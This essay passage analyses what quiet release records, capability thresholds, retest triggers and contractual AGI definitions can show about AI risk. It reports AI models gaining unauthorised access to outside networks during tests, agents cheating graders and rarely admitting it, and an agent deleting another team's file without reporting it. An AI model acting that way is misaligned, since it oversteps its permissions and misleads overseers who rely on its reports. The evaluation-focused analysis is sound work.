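If every release had about a 14% risk of causing severe harm, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that twenty releases in a row caused none.

| Quiet releases in a row | Highest risk per release at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A company that released a model every month would need almost 25 years to bring the limit down to 1%.

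The 14% figure is a limit, not an estimate of the risk, and it is probably far too high for the chatbots of the past few years. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. It assumes that every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, and after n quiet releases the estimated chance of harm from the next one is 1/(n + 2), or 4.5% for twenty. Someone who started with a much more optimistic view would end with a lower estimate, but mostly because of that starting view. If they believed the risk was 1% as firmly as if they had already seen a hundred releases, twenty quiet ones would lower their estimate only to 0.8%.

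A quiet record is much stronger evidence about harms that can arise in any conversation than about harms that only a few users could cause. If a model has had a billion conversations without a certain kind of failure, and each was an independent chance for it to happen, the failure rate is below about three in a billion at 95% confidence. If a developer first opens a new model to a small group, and their first million conversations pass without the failure, it can put the limit at about three in a million before anyone else has access. Gradual release is good at catching such failures, but much worse at catching a harm that requires one unusual user with a laboratory, because a million ordinary conversations may not include that user.

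The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of how people can miss it. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident from January.

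Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is a better kind of quiet record because Anthropic looked for incidents and can describe how it searched. People are unlikely to overlook a disaster that kills thousands, though they might overlook AI's part in it. If they recognise only half of all severe AI harms, the limit from twenty quiet releases doubles from 14% to 28%. Very recent releases also shouldn't count in full. If eight of the twenty came out too recently for any harm to have appeared, only twelve are informative, and the limit rises from 14% to 22%.

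These figures apply to the next model only if it resembles the earlier ones, so they may not hold for a much more capable one.

### What a quiet year shows about transformation

The other conclusion, that a model isn't transformative, calls for Bayes' rule. It gives the odds that a model is transformative after a quiet period:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(quiet | transformative) / P(quiet | not transformative)

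Suppose someone thinks a model has a 20% chance of being transformative (odds of 0.25). They also think a transformative model would have a 30% chance of causing visible disruption within a year, and that any other model would certainly cause none. A year without disruption should then multiply their odds by 0.7, to 0.175, which lowers the probability by only about five percentage points, to 14.9%.

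| Chance that a transformative model would visibly disrupt society within the window | Belief that the model is transformative, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 1.0% |

If a model has a 20% chance of being transformative, a year without disruption lowers that to 1% only if a transformative model would have had a 96% chance of causing disruption by then. The quiet year is weaker evidence if ordinary models sometimes cause disruption too. For example, if the chance of disruption within the year is 30% for a transformative model and 10% for an ordinary one, the probability that the model is transformative falls only from 20% to 16.3%.

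Most models don't stay at the frontier for a year. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about eleven weeks. If the chance of disruption is 30% over a year and the rate is constant, the chance over eleven weeks is only about 7%, so eleven quiet weeks would lower the belief from 20% to 18.8%. Several quiet years would be more convincing, but only if each gave the model a new chance to cause disruption. Five independent quiet years would lower the belief to 4%. If a law kept AI out of hospitals and courts for all five, the later years would add little evidence to the first.

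A quiet record can still be useful when the event would be hard to miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. That seems reasonable, because if a widely available model could do all the research in a field by itself, someone would probably have announced it within three months. METR also relied on the results of its own tests.

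METR nevertheless found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey about the model's use, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer may not matter much, but counting it that way is the same mistake as treating a quiet record as a negative result without asking whether anyone would have spoken up.

### Why a dangerous or transformative model might leave a quiet record

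Slow adoption is the most familiar reason a quiet record can mislead. American factories took decades to get much out of electricity, and companies tend to delay automation layoffs until downturns, so a quiet period may reflect how fast businesses reorganise more than what a model can do. Slow adoption also makes a quiet record weaker evidence of safety. A model may mostly draft emails in its first months and be approving payments and running laboratory equipment two years later, and its record with emails will not be much of a guide to how safely it does the later work.

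Another reason is that companies use some models only internally. One example is Model 2, which Anthropic had not released when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described Model 2 as slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. A public record of harm can't include what such a model does inside the company, unless the company discloses it or the effects spread outside.

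Automated AI research, in particular, could advance a long way without any outward sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Employment statistics or a list of incidents could not have shown this.

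Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities. Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts to misuse a model, half of which would succeed without safeguards, and the safeguards block 99% of those. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success, so there is a 61% chance that all 100 fail and the record shows no successful misuse, even though the same model without safeguards would have enabled about fifty crimes.

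This matters because safeguards can fail. Someone may steal the model or get around its filters, or a filter may have a hole in it. A commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its assessment of that risk for the worse. No publicly known mass-casualty attack followed, so anyone watching only for harm couldn't have told the months with the gap from those without it.

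### Jumps between versions

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that show how little we can learn about a model from its predecessor's record. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to test whether models can break in unaided. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

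AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show how often the public versions could break into a real company, but they are good evidence of a large difference between the models.

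General capability scores gave little warning, since Astra initially scored only four points above Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More detailed cybersecurity tests make the change look less sudden, because Sol already sometimes succeeded and Astra still often failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared the two models on several sets of tasks. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easy real-world challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

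Gradual improvement can produce an abrupt change on a test that requires many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.8% | 94% |

Real models can retry a step, and steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough picture. But it is a reason to record how far models get as well as whether they finish. AISI did this with an earlier 32-step network, on which Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. A record of only completed attacks would have been empty before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

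Real-world harm resembles the count of completed attacks, because an attempt that fails at step 25 may leave no victim and no incident report. A record of harm can therefore remain empty until a version of the model completes an attack.

In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely, meaning that its models probably don't have hidden harmful aims that affect most of what they do. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. But Anthropic also warns, in its list of limitations, that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Experience with earlier models is a legitimate part of the case, but this limitation applies most strongly to the models for which Anthropic needs the argument.

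### Capability thresholds set in advance

Companies can act before harm occurs by deciding in advance which abilities will trigger which precautions. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which has separate thresholds for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The 2025 version defines "High" capability as that which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability as that which could create unprecedented ones. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development, so the requirement covers models that only the company's staff can use.

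A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of capability and strengthened its safeguards. It thus put the burden of proof on the claim that the model is harmless, as it had with GPT-5 and biological weapons.

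AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Twelve successes out of twelve on the Zero Energy network imply a success rate of at least 78% there at 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives 14% for twenty quiet releases. The test partly matches OpenAI's definition, because the network was hardened and the models worked alone. But it used a single simulated network, and the first part of the definition requires "many" real systems. The definition doesn't specify how many systems are enough, how well defended they have to be, or how often the model has to succeed.

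A measurable version might require a model to break into at least half of ten hardened networks, unaided and for less than $1,000 each, with defenders present. Evaluators could run that test before a release. It would miss some dangerous models, such as one that can break into only four of the networks if those four resemble most hospitals' systems. Precise thresholds have this drawback, but an evaluator using this one could announce that a model had failed, which is difficult when the threshold is "many".

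A model can have a quiet record and still cross a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra had been public for three months when AISI published its results, and no publicly known attack seemed to have met a demanding test of disruption. The model was therefore acceptable under the informal rule, even though it belonged in the most dangerous category under OpenAI's own threshold. These descriptions could both be accurate, because the record reflects the model with its safeguards during those three months, while the threshold concerns what the model can do without those safeguards.

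### When to test again

A threshold is useful only if someone checks whether a new model has reached it. Full evaluations are slow, so companies have used simpler measurements to decide when to run one. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a gain on automated tests in risky fields equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods.

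The adjustment is necessary because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a trigger based on raw compute would have missed it. But the adjustment also makes the trigger harder to measure, because a developer can count the operations in a training run but has to estimate how much its methods have improved, usually by comparing test scores with those of older models. Two teams could reasonably disagree about whether a gain was threefold or fivefold.

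The six-month trigger is easy to check, but models now improve a great deal in six months. On METR's newer tasks, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it triples in six months and quadruples in a little over seven. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra within about three months. A company that relied only on the six-month trigger could have used Sol's failures in cybersecurity tests to justify releasing Astra.

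A time limit is still worth having, since even an unchanged model can become more capable. When OpenAI changed two settings in the harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled. A trigger based only on new training would miss such changes. It is probably better to retest after a set gain on a quick test, a set number of months, or a major change in the tools or access that people give the model, whichever comes first. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for companies to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, compute, stage of development or user access, among other things.

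### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code also contains a careful version of the inference from one model to the next. A company that signs it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. To do so, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The company can then skip some duties, such as having independent external evaluators test the model for that risk.

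This is much better than the informal rule, because the company must show that the models are alike rather than assume it. On the cybersecurity tests that Irregular ran, GPT-6 Astra would clearly have failed a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result depends heavily on the margin, however, and "negligible" could describe margins of different sizes. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model and takes ten benchmarks, each with independent random error. With no margin, it has a 50% chance of scoring no higher than the reference model on each benchmark, and only a 0.1% chance of doing so on all ten. With a margin of one standard error of the difference between the two scores, it passes all ten 18% of the time. With a margin of two standard errors, it passes 79% of the time, but more models that really are slightly more capable also pass.

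The benchmarks also can't be too easy or too hard. Sol and Astra both scored zero on Irregular's Elite challenges, so a comparison using only those would have shown no difference between them. A sensible rule would be to count only benchmarks on which the reference model scored between, say, 10% and 90%.

Anthropic tried a related approach in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and extended the assessment to future models "within a specified scope of applicability". A stated scope makes the inference testable, because anyone can check whether a new model falls inside it. Unlike the informal rule, the argument also stops applying once a model falls outside that scope.

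### How measurable the replacements are

Companies have made less progress in setting numbers for these rules. In 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and hardly any company had given a number for how much risk it would accept. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called for quantitative thresholds.

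Risk limits and capability thresholds need different evidence. Evaluators can directly test a capability threshold such as "the model breaks into at least half of ten networks." People ultimately care about limits on risk, such as "the model has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a thousand deaths." But by the formula for quiet releases, it would take about 30,000 releases without such a disaster to support that claim at 95% confidence. Companies would have to estimate the risk from a chain of assumptions about who might misuse the model, how much it would help them and how often safeguards would fail. The resulting figure can look precise and still rest on a lot of guesswork, though critics can at least identify which assumption they reject.

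Evaluators are also running out of tests for capability thresholds. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Relying partly on past trends and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A model that passes every available test is at least as capable as the tests require, but those tests can't show that it is below a higher threshold.

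Misalignment is harder to measure than capability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She also finds companies' claims about this risk too imprecise to verify or disprove. Setting a threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a threshold can only be applied to something that can be measured.

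*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

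If the risk is low mainly because capability is low, each more capable model weakens the conclusion, even if nothing goes wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the assessment would return "low" 80% of the time even if it were. By Bayes' rule, a result of "low" then reduces that chance only to about 17%, a smaller reduction than the one from the quiet year.

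## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Even when a threshold is set in advance, someone must decide whether a model has reached it. That decision can be worth billions of dollars, and the people who know most about the model often stand to gain or lose from it. The best-known example is the AGI clause in the agreements between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

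OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The company's 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same words, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI has said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (Fortune, 2024).

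Under this version, OpenAI decided whether the threshold had been crossed, but it had almost nothing to measure. The definition doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or whether AI has to be better, cheaper or both. OpenAI also had a reason to declare the threshold crossed, because doing so would have let it withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft.

Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public evidence, including a December 2024 report by The Information.

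Profit is much easier to measure than "economically valuable work", because accountants already audit it. But the reported condition concerns the *ability* to generate profit, which can't be determined from accounts. Suppose a new system earns $5 billion in its first year. At that rate it would take 20 years to earn a total of $100 billion, but if its profits doubled every year, it would pass that total in its fifth year. Whether it already has the ability depends on which forecast the judge believes.

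The $100 billion figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors rather than any measure of intelligence. It protected Microsoft, which could lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to pay its investors in full. As a test of AGI, it could easily give the wrong result, because a very popular narrow product might earn $100 billion, and a system with every human ability might earn nothing if competitors gave away something similar.

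In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. But OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

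The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds had a clear unit, but OpenAI's announcement gave no figure. As with any compute limit, better training methods could let Microsoft build a much stronger model without exceeding them.

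Having a panel review OpenAI's declaration of AGI made the verdict more independent but no more precise. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, their criteria or a definition of AGI. If the panel had to define AGI itself, the choice of members could have decided the result. On the published terms, the panel would rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but not force an overdue one.

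In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Outsiders learned little from this, because neither company had published the definition then in force. Two months later the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage of revenue but with a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

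| Version | Definition of AGI | Judge | What outsiders or auditors could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Almost nothing |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Profits so far, but not the ability to earn more |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Compute used by Microsoft, and the dates on which some rights end |
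| April 2026 | Not needed for the published terms | None needed | Dates, revenue and the cap on payments |

### What removing the trigger shows

Willison concludes that the April amendment ended the AGI clause. Aguilera Briones is more cautious and notes that the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms, whether the panel still has a role, or whether anyone had found the trigger unworkable. OpenAI's announcement mentions simplicity and predictability but not AGI.

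A simpler agreement also made commercial sense. Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026) reports that OpenAI was moving towards selling shares to the public and had begun to rely on other cloud providers. Share buyers would have found the old terms hard to value. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year for five years, but a panel's verdict could end the payments at any time after the first year. The total could then be anywhere from $5 billion to $25 billion.

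The amendment is good evidence that both companies preferred having fixed dates and a cap to arguing about AGI. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible to measure, or that OpenAI was close to it or far from it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" the previous August, according to The Decoder, but the companies still made it a condition of their October agreement.

The amendment also made announcing AGI less consequential. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, his remark did not affect the published payment terms. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue if the panel agreed.

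### Other possible judges

Other industries have learned to avoid triggers that people can argue about. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. Some now use the wind speed at a particular place as the trigger, instead of the insurance industry's total losses or a government's declaration of an emergency. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

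These triggers reduce disputes but can miss what people care about. A hurricane might destroy a town while the wind at the measuring station, thirty miles away, stays just below the threshold. The bondholders then keep their money and the insurer has to cover the loss. A benchmark score used as a trigger for AGI could fail in the same way.

Official statistics have a similar advantage. The two sides of the August 2026 growth bet could use American GDP figures because a government agency publishes them publicly and has no stake in the bet. But statistics offices can only settle questions about what they measure, and none measures the share of valuable work at which AI outperforms people.

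On a forecasting site such as Metaculus, administrators decide how a question resolves. They mostly apply the wording that forecasters saw, which works well until the wording becomes outdated. One of Metaculus's AGI questions, for example, refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. An administrator could annul the question, accept a similar contest, or wait for someone to revive the prize. Accepting a similar contest may be closest to the question's intent, but it is unfair to anyone who relied on the literal wording.

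Forecasters have proposed "resolution councils" for questions that have no data source. These groups would study the evidence and give their best judgement. A council might estimate the share of people's 2023 work that AI has since automated. Its members would have to work out how many hours people now need to produce the same things, and decide whether a chatbot's medical advice is a close enough substitute for a phone call with a nurse.

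A council can correct individual mistakes. If each of five members independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But this advantage disappears if all five rely on the same misleading report from a company. And if one side appoints three members who always vote its way, the other two can't change the result. The rules for choosing members and giving them evidence can therefore matter more than the size of the council.

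The law can give regulators the power to demand evidence and enforce the result, which is an advantage over all these judges. Regulators can also let companies challenge a verdict, as the European Union does with its presumption of systemic risk. But a regulator depends on companies for much of its information, and political pressure may influence its decisions.

If a contract or law leaves a term unclear, a court may have to decide what it means. When Musk first sued OpenAI, the technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out that a jury might effectively have to define AGI, and that the jurors would probably know very little about the technology. Unlike OpenAI's board, though, they would have no money at stake. An expert panel is meant to combine the board's knowledge with the jury's independence, but this is difficult because many experts in the field have worked for AI companies or hold shares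 in them.

### Goodhart's law

Even an honest judge can decide wrongly if people have learned to game the measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the more general idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

A benchmark score depends both on a model's ability and on how closely its developer has prepared it for that benchmark. When little depends on the score, developers have less reason to prepare for the test, so a higher score usually means a better model. If a contract pays $1 billion for reaching 90%, a developer could gain the last ten points by spending $200 million on a better model, or by spending $2 million on training data that closely resembles the test. The second option may leave the model no better at anything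 else. A benchmark could therefore work well for years in research papers and fail soon once a contract payment depends on it.

Developers may game a test in either direction, depending on which result benefits them. Under the original AGI clause, OpenAI would have gained from a high score. Under a safety rule, a developer may want a low score, and can get one by testing the model without its best tools or by giving it too little time. A developer can also stay below the European compute threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Even with a profit test, a company can delay reaching a $100 billion total by spending more on research.

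Evaluators can make tests harder to game by keeping questions secret, replacing them regularly and using several tests that would each take a lot of separate preparation. They also need to check how a model got its score, because the model itself may have cheated.

### Why evaluators have to check transcripts

Developers often train AI agents by rewarding results that a grader accepts, so an agent can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

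Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the amount of free space would have counted this as a success.

Cheating rates vary between tests, but Gray Swan's figures suggest how much checking an evaluator might need to do. METR's suite of 228 tasks, with six attempts at each, produces 1,368 transcripts. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, about 11 would involve cheating, which could raise the overall success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. At 62.8%, about 860 would, making the success rate almost useless as a measure of ability.

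Cheating can change the verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% after removing the passes that involved cheating. The average model would therefore meet a 40% threshold only if those passes counted. Telling the models not to cheat helped, but even under the strictest instructions, which warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

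Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested for cheating had attempted it. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so evaluators can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

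AISI uses another model to search the transcripts for cheating, and people also review them. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case its search tool found, and warned that the tool could have missed others. Human review is especially important when cheating is rare. Suppose a tool flags 95% of cheated runs and 2% of honest ones. In METR's 1,368 transcripts, with a cheating rate of 0.8%, it would flag about 10 cheated runs and 27 honest ones. Most of the flagged runs would be honest, but people would have only 37 transcripts to read closely.

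A panel that sees only a company's final scores can't make these checks. Its terms would need to include access to the transcripts and enough time to read them.

### Auditing the definition and the judge

Aguilera Briones's framework, published in June 2026, evaluates a definition of AGI by how well it could settle a public dispute, drawing on Carnap's idea of explication. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

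- **Clear test:** competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires a wide range of abilities, chosen before anyone sees the results, or success in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Autonomy:** it specifies whether a system has to set its own goals or can wait for instructions.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the people or other standard that the system has to match.
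- **Stability:** results remain comparable over time, and any change applies only to later cases.

| Type of definition | Example | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Matches people on most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
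| Psychometric | The ten-ability AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. The charter's definition gets only "partial" on every criterion, which helps explain why it was a poor basis for a contract. None of the definitions rates "high" for stability, even though a contract or law may have to last for years. ARC-AGI loses marks here because its second version was harder than its first, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

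The claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks holds only under the performance-based definition. That definition lets someone choose tasks on which AI beats the adult, while the psychometric definition requires AI to match the adult across all ten abilities. Someone could therefore use the phrase "well-educated adult" to suggest the stricter psychometric standard while applying the easier performance-based test.

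Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring. The performance-based definition was reconstructed from common arguments rather than taken from a particular person's proposal, so its low ratings partly reflect how Aguilera Briones worded it. The framework includes written scoring rules that others could use, but nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would agree.

The other part of the framework is an audit of who controls the definition. It covers who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the verdict, and whether outsiders can verify or appeal it. The audit has no score, because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. Under the original AGI clause, OpenAI had written the definition, stood to gain if AGI was declared, and controlled the board that would declare it. The 2025 panel added outside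 verification, but OpenAI and Microsoft could still rewrite the clause, and they did so six months later.

AI companies' safety thresholds have some of the same problems. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each write their own thresholds and decide whether their models have reached them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders make the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. Anthropic does publish risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and it aims to have outsiders review its work.

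A country that adopts someone else's definition may not know how the rule works or be able to change it, unlike a company that certifies its own model. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries together receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of the world's output. If one of them copied a foreign threshold into its law, whoever wrote it could later revise it without consulting that country. To protect itself, the country would need people who could examine the revision and the legal power to reject it, but it wouldn't have to write its own benchmark.
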